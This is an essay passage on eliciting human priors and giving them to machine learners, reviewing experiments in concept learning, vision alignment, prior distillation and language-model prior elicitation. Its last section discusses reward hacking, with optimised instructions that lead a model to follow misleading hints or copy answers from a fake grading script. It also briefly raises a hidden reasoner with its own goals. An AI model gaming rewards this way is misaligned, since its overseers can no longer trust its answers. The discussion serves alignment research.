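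Others doubt that there are coherent beliefs beneath the noise. Researchers in the tradition that Tversky and Kahneman started think that people use mental shortcuts, and that the question influences which shortcut they use. For example, people give different probabilities that someone is a lawyer and that he is "a tax, corporate, patent, or other type of lawyer", although the two descriptions mean the same thing. Listing typical examples tends to raise the estimate, and listing unusual ones can lower it. If someone gives different answers to two versions of the same question, it isn't obvious that either answer is her prior.

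Zhu and colleagues reply that the examples affect which cases come to mind, so people's answers can differ even if their beliefs are the same. This is plausible, but it makes their view harder to test, because differences in which cases come to mind could explain almost any pattern of answers. Xue and Rahnev, in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, make a related complaint about the broad claim that human thought is Bayesian. They recommend testing the narrower claim that people's minds actually carry out the steps of Bayes' rule.

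A designer could check more directly by estimating the noise from one set of questions, using it to correct people's answers to differently worded questions, and seeing whether the corrected answers agree. If they do, she can reasonably treat them as measurements of a single prior. If they don't, she will have to choose a wording, and the machine's prior will depend partly on her choice.

She could also show people the contradiction and let them resolve it. People who learn that every "ing" word has "n" as its sixth letter will probably change their estimates, but they could lower the first or raise the second, and the rules of probability don't determine which. The economist was in a similar position when the statistician showed her what her curve implied. People's revised answers may be better and closer to an endorsed prior, but they don't show what people believed before anyone asked.

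## What has happened when machines were given human priors?

Researchers who have measured people's judgements can try to give a machine the prior behind them. Ellis (2023) did this in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* with a program that learns rules from examples. Given the examples, a language model proposes rules in English, such as "powers of two". The program translates each rule into code, works out which cases fit it, and uses Bayes' theorem to compare the rules.

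Suppose someone draws four numbers at random from those between 1 and 100 that fit a hidden rule, and gets 16, 8, 2 and 64. There are 50 even numbers but only six powers of two from 2 to 64, so each draw favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by 50 to 6, and all four together favour it by about 4,800 to 1. But "powers of two except 32" covers only five numbers, so the draws favour it over "powers of two" by about 2 to 1. Few people would take this rule seriously, and a program needs a suitable prior to reject it too.

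Ellis's program summarises each rule written in English as 384 numbers and weights each one. Ellis adjusted the weights until the program's predictions came as close as possible to the share of people who had said that a new case fitted the rule. People didn't have to assign probabilities to the rules themselves, which they find hard.

The larger of two tests used the answers of 1,596 people who had tried to learn 112 rules about coloured shapes. For each batch of shapes, they marked the ones they thought fitted the rule, then saw the correct answers. On answers that Ellis had held back from the fitting, the program accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in people's responses, and its accuracy was within 3 per cent of theirs. Fitting the prior to people was critical. A prior taken straight from a language model depended too much on how a rule was worded.

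Ellis then asked 16 people to learn two new rules, one that picked out shapes of the most common colour and one that picked out shapes of the rarest. Using the prior from the older data, the program correctly predicted that people would learn the first rule after two batches. It predicted that they would need four batches to learn the second, but they needed three.

This comes close to Christiano's search for Z, because the hypotheses are readable and their prior comes from people. But each rule was only about a sentence long, and code calculated how well it fitted the examples, whereas Christiano's scheme relies on human judgements for the fit as well as the prior.

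### Patterns and photographs

A human prior can also make a machine worse at a task. *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022) showed this with grids of 16 squares, each red or white. One person saw a grid with a single square covered and guessed its colour, assuming that a very simple rule had produced the pattern. The next person saw the completed grid with another square covered. After many rounds, the researchers kept the 500 most common patterns. They also trained a small network to fill in covered squares as people had. It did so with over 99 per cent accuracy, and they used it to generate a second set of patterns with similar statistics.

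People and programs then played a game with both sets. They started with one red square showing and had to uncover the other red squares while turning over as few white ones as possible. People did better on the patterns that came from people. A program did better on the machine-made patterns, even though it had been trained only on the patterns from people, so it had evidently not learned what people recognise in them.

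Kumar and colleagues next trained the program to predict a numerical summary of people's verbal descriptions of each pattern while it also learned the game. The program improved on people's patterns and got worse on the machine-made ones, so its results now resembled people's. Training with computer-written descriptions, which only listed the positions of the red squares, also improved its play, but it was still better on the machine-made patterns. The researchers think people's descriptions worked because they contain abstract ideas, such as "U shape".

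The experiment shows that human descriptions can pass on a human inductive bias, but not that the bias is good, since it helped on patterns that people's expectations had produced.

The best evidence that human judgements help with unfamiliar cases comes from Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They took existing judgements in which people had picked the odd one out of three photos. They adjusted one vision model to imitate these judgements, used it to label a much larger set of photos, and trained several other vision models on the labels.

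The researchers then collected new human judgements. When the three photos showed broadly different kinds of thing, the original models agreed with the majority of people between 36 and 57 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 33. After the adjustment, agreement rose to between 66 and 69 per cent. One original model had placed lizards close to plants because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds, but the adjusted version placed them with other animals.

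The adjustment also improved results on tasks unrelated to picking the odd one out. When the models had to learn each category from a single labelled photo, the adjusted models did better in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy also rose consistently on tests where the new photos came from different subgroups than the training photos, and by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photos that models tend to get wrong but people don't.

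These gains matter because they include cases of distribution shift, where the choice of prior makes the most difference. However, the right answers in these tests were mostly categories that people had invented, such as kinds of pet or flower. Knowing which things people consider similar naturally helps to predict how people sort them. The same adjustment might not help a model sort proteins by how they fold.

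### More accurate or more human?

Ellis also fitted the prior for accuracy on the task instead of agreement with people. The program became slightly more accurate than people but predicted their answers less well. So the most human prior was not quite the most accurate one, even on puzzles designed for people.

Part of what makes people's answers human may lie outside their prior. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, studied a game in which people see a few numbers from a hidden program and judge which others it would produce. The researchers trained a network to imitate a Bayesian model of the game, then trained it further on people's answers. They also adjusted the Bayesian model itself. The table gives the correlation between each version's predictions and people's answers about number sets not used to train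 or adjust it, where 1 is perfect.

| Version | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|
| Original Bayesian model | 0.66 |
| Bayesian model with its prior refitted to people | 0.67 |
| Bayesian model with its prior and likelihoods refitted | 0.78 |
| Network trained only on people's answers | 0.54 |
| Network trained on the Bayesian model, then on people's answers | 0.81 |

Refitting the prior alone made almost no difference, although the researchers could change the probability of each of the model's 5,084 hypotheses separately. This may be because people use hypotheses the model lacks. Ellis got a close fit to a smaller set of answers from the same kind of game by adjusting a prior over rules in English, which can express far more. Alternatively, people may not be following Bayes' rule. When the numbers were 66 and 78, the Bayesian model gave "multiples of 6" a probability of 53 per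 cent, but most people seem to have missed this rule or found it unconvincing, and a machine that copied them would miss it too.

The effect of presentation order is clearer evidence that people depart from Bayes' rule. People who see 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 39, in that order, tend to settle early on numbers around 30 and stick to this. If 31 comes sixth instead of second, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. No prior can explain the difference, because a Bayesian multiplies the same likelihoods in either order and gets the same posterior.

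Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, reproduced this effect with a program that keeps only a limited number of hypotheses at a time. A language model generates the hypotheses, and the program revises them as each number arrives. With 20 hypotheses instead of 70, the program imitated people who were also trying to remember something else. In another game, where players work out a hidden rule by building shapes, more computing power made the program more like people at first but eventually less like them.

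A designer who fits a machine to people's answers may therefore copy the limits of their memory and attention along with their prior. She could reduce this risk by giving people plenty of time, or by showing them the evidence in several orders. She could also fit a program with these limits built in, then remove the limits and keep the prior.

The game of Go provides stronger evidence against copying people. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from records of human games. A year later DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself and beat the earlier version 100 games to none. DeepMind also trained a network on human games for comparison. That network predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse.

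In Go, a program can play millions of games and find out who won each one. With so much reliable feedback, it has little need of a human prior, and imitating people's mistakes only holds it back. Christiano's argument is about questions where people can't check the answers, or can't check them until it is too late. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence against using human priors for problems like Go, but much weaker evidence against using them to forecast a new kind of disaster.

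### Building a prior in from outside

Researchers can also write down a prior and try to put it into a network. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) did this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, using a prior over artificial languages. Each language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as any number of copies of AB. The prior favoured languages with short descriptions. The researchers chose it themselves instead of measuring it in people, so the experiment tests whether a chosen prior can be put into a network.

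The researchers drew thousands of languages from the prior. For each one, they made a copy of the network, trained the copy on some strings from the language, and tested it on others. They then adjusted the original network's parameters so that a new copy would learn that language better. After many rounds, the network had starting parameters from which it could learn a new language quickly.

On 56 languages that it hadn't practised on, the network learned from about as few examples as a Bayesian program with a similar prior. An ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many. The Bayesian program took between a minute and a week to learn a language, while the network never took more than two and a half minutes. The network could also learn from 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children, far too many for the Bayesian program. The network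 learned some features of English better than an ordinary network did, such as the nesting of one phrase inside another.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that this method gives the network a good starting point, not a prior. A Bayesian's prior keeps counting against unlikely hypotheses however long she studies the same data, but nothing in the network's later training penalises it for moving away from its starting point. McCoy and Griffiths had trained the network on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues trained it for longer, it fitted the training strings better and new strings worse.

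They also tested the network on a language in which a number of As must be followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples with at most 16 As, the network got a perfect score on the 25 most common strings. It correctly predicted where a string should end for up to 38 As, but made errors on longer strings. With 100,000 examples, some with as many as 37 As, that limit rose only to 45. The Bayesian program had learned the rule itself, which works for any number of As.

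Memorising alone wouldn't explain the change from 16 to 38, so the network's starting point did help it beyond the cases it had seen. But the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to give an AI system a human prior and then train it on a lot of data. In Christiano's formula, the prior stays in the score throughout the search, but a network whose prior exists only in its starting parameters could lose it during training, and tests on common cases might not reveal this.

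More recently, *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) reported training a transformer only on artificial sequences drawn from a constructed prior, with no natural language. The model could then learn to predict natural language from the text in its context. So a designed prior can be useful well beyond the artificial data used to teach it. But it need not be much like a child's prior, because very different assumptions can help predict the same text.

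### What language models absorb from text

Christiano's claim that networks start from a prior people wouldn't endorse dates from 2020. Developers now usually start with a language model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and the expectations it has learned act as its prior for any new task. Perhaps this training alone gives models a human prior.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran iterated learning with GPT-4 in place of people, on life spans and the other everyday quantities from the earlier experiment. After 12 rounds in each of 100 chains, GPT-4's most common answers were close to people's. The human results were available only as graphs, so Zhu and Griffiths compared the two by eye. On the reigns of pharaohs, GPT-4 avoided people's usual mistake and gave more realistic figures, presumably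 because its training data included text about ancient Egypt.

GPT-4 also seemed to share an odd human prior about coins. In each round, the researchers told it how many heads had come up in ten tosses and asked it to predict how many would come up in the next hundred. The chains mostly ended with predictions of nearly all heads or nearly all tails, as chains of people had.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed that a model with no such prior could give the same result. Suppose the model repeats the proportion it has seen, so that after six heads in ten tosses it predicts 60 in a hundred. The next ten tosses, drawn at that rate, will vary by chance, and sooner or later a set of ten will be all heads or all tails. From then on, the model's prediction never changes. If the chains start from six heads, 60 per cent of them will end with all heads and 40 per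 cent with all tails. In a chain that reveals a real prior, the starting point shouldn't affect the final result.

Cui and Yu therefore started chains from different numbers of heads. GPT-4o mini's final answers depended on the starting number, as they would if it repeated the proportions it saw. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers clustered around half heads wherever the chain started, which is what most people would expect of a coin. On life spans, all six models they tested settled on similar distributions, so that result looks sound. The coin result may have come from the method. People in the human chains may also have repeated the proportions they saw, so their results are open to the same doubt.

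Models differ more in their predictions about people. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) tested 20 language models using a game in which one player sends money to another, the amount triples, and the second player decides how much to return. In experiments with people, the second player returns about 37 per cent on average. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human distribution. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns, and two other models predicted that players would follow one of two distinct patterns.

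The human figures record what players returned, so a model that matches them is accurate about people but doesn't necessarily share their expectations, which may be too high or too low. Models that users rated more highly were no closer to the human figures, so human-like expectations don't seem to come automatically with general ability. Models that gave riskier answers on a safety test were somewhat closer. But the researchers examined three correlations, and if none were real, there would be about an 11 per cent chance of at least one looking this strong.

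Other comparisons give a mixed picture:

- In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two language models stated stronger expectations than people did that pilots would be men, and their answers varied less. Asking some of the questions in a different order also changed the models' answers but not people's.
- *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) looked at events with two possible causes, as when either rain or a sprinkler could have wet a lawn. Learning that the sprinkler was on should make rain less probable. People adjust for this too little, and most of the models adjusted more than people did.
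- Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave small models random letters and asked how far a cipher had shifted the alphabet. Random letters are no evidence for any of the 26 possible shifts, yet each model had clear preferences, and these differed from model to model. They can't all be people's preferences too.

The stereotypes about pilots may come from the text that models are trained on. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) suggests that models pick up biases even from studies that describe them as biases. If so, a model could learn the gambler's fallacy from a psychology paper that warns against it, and so acquire a human prior that people don't endorse.

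Researchers also disagree about whether networks learn language with anything like a child's assumptions. They test this with "impossible languages", whose rules no human language would use. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that models learn some of these as easily as real languages and need vastly more text than a child hears. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) also concludes that models fail to tell possible languages from impossible ones. But *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) cites an experiment in which every impossible version of English was harder to learn than English. It claims only that some of the models' biases suit human language, not that models share all of ours. Both sides could be right about the languages they tested, since a network may find some unnatural rules hard and others easy.

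I think pretraining has made Christiano's claim out of date for everyday subjects that people write about a lot. GPT-4's prior over life spans was nothing like an untrained network's. But more than one set of rules can fit the same text, and the network's inductive bias still affects which one it learns. In the earlier experiment with OLMo3-32B, the rules the model followed changed from one stage of pretraining to another while ordinary test scores stayed steady. Christiano was most worried about cases where nobody can check the answers. These studies can't rule out a hidden reasoner with its own goals, because it could give perfectly human answers about life spans.

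### Instructions without a human prior

The instructions that Biddulph and Carroll optimised, described earlier, serve much the same purpose as Z. But they searched using only the reward, whereas Christiano's search also takes into account how plausible people find Z.

One of the three tasks consisted of multiple-choice questions. Half of them came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following the hint. An instruction to trust hints would score well in such a search, no matter how bad people thought it was.

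Adding a human prior might not prevent this, since a large set of such questions could outweigh it. When Biddulph and Carroll removed the objectionable instructions after the search, the model exploited the reward less and did better at what they actually wanted. No amount of data can override this kind of removal, but people have to recognise what needs removing.

This wasn't always easy to automate. In a few cases, the language model that edited the instructions deleted the main description of the bad strategy but left fragments that still encouraged it. One fragment, which described the model as a logic engine that worked with a grading script, made the model more likely to copy a wrong answer from a fake script in the question. Because the fragment sounds harmless, someone judging it on its face would probably have given it a fairly high prior.

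Instructions had earned less reward than reinforcement learning on two of the three tasks. Giving the search some answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning narrowed the gap. This suggests that some of the missing strategies could be put into words, and that the difficulty lay partly in finding them.

Ellis's program has the human prior that Biddulph and Carroll's search lacks, but it has only learned rules about numbers and shapes. An obvious next experiment would be to run a similar search, ask people to compare the plausibility of rival instructions during it, add their judgements to its score, and test the result on cases that differ from the training examples.
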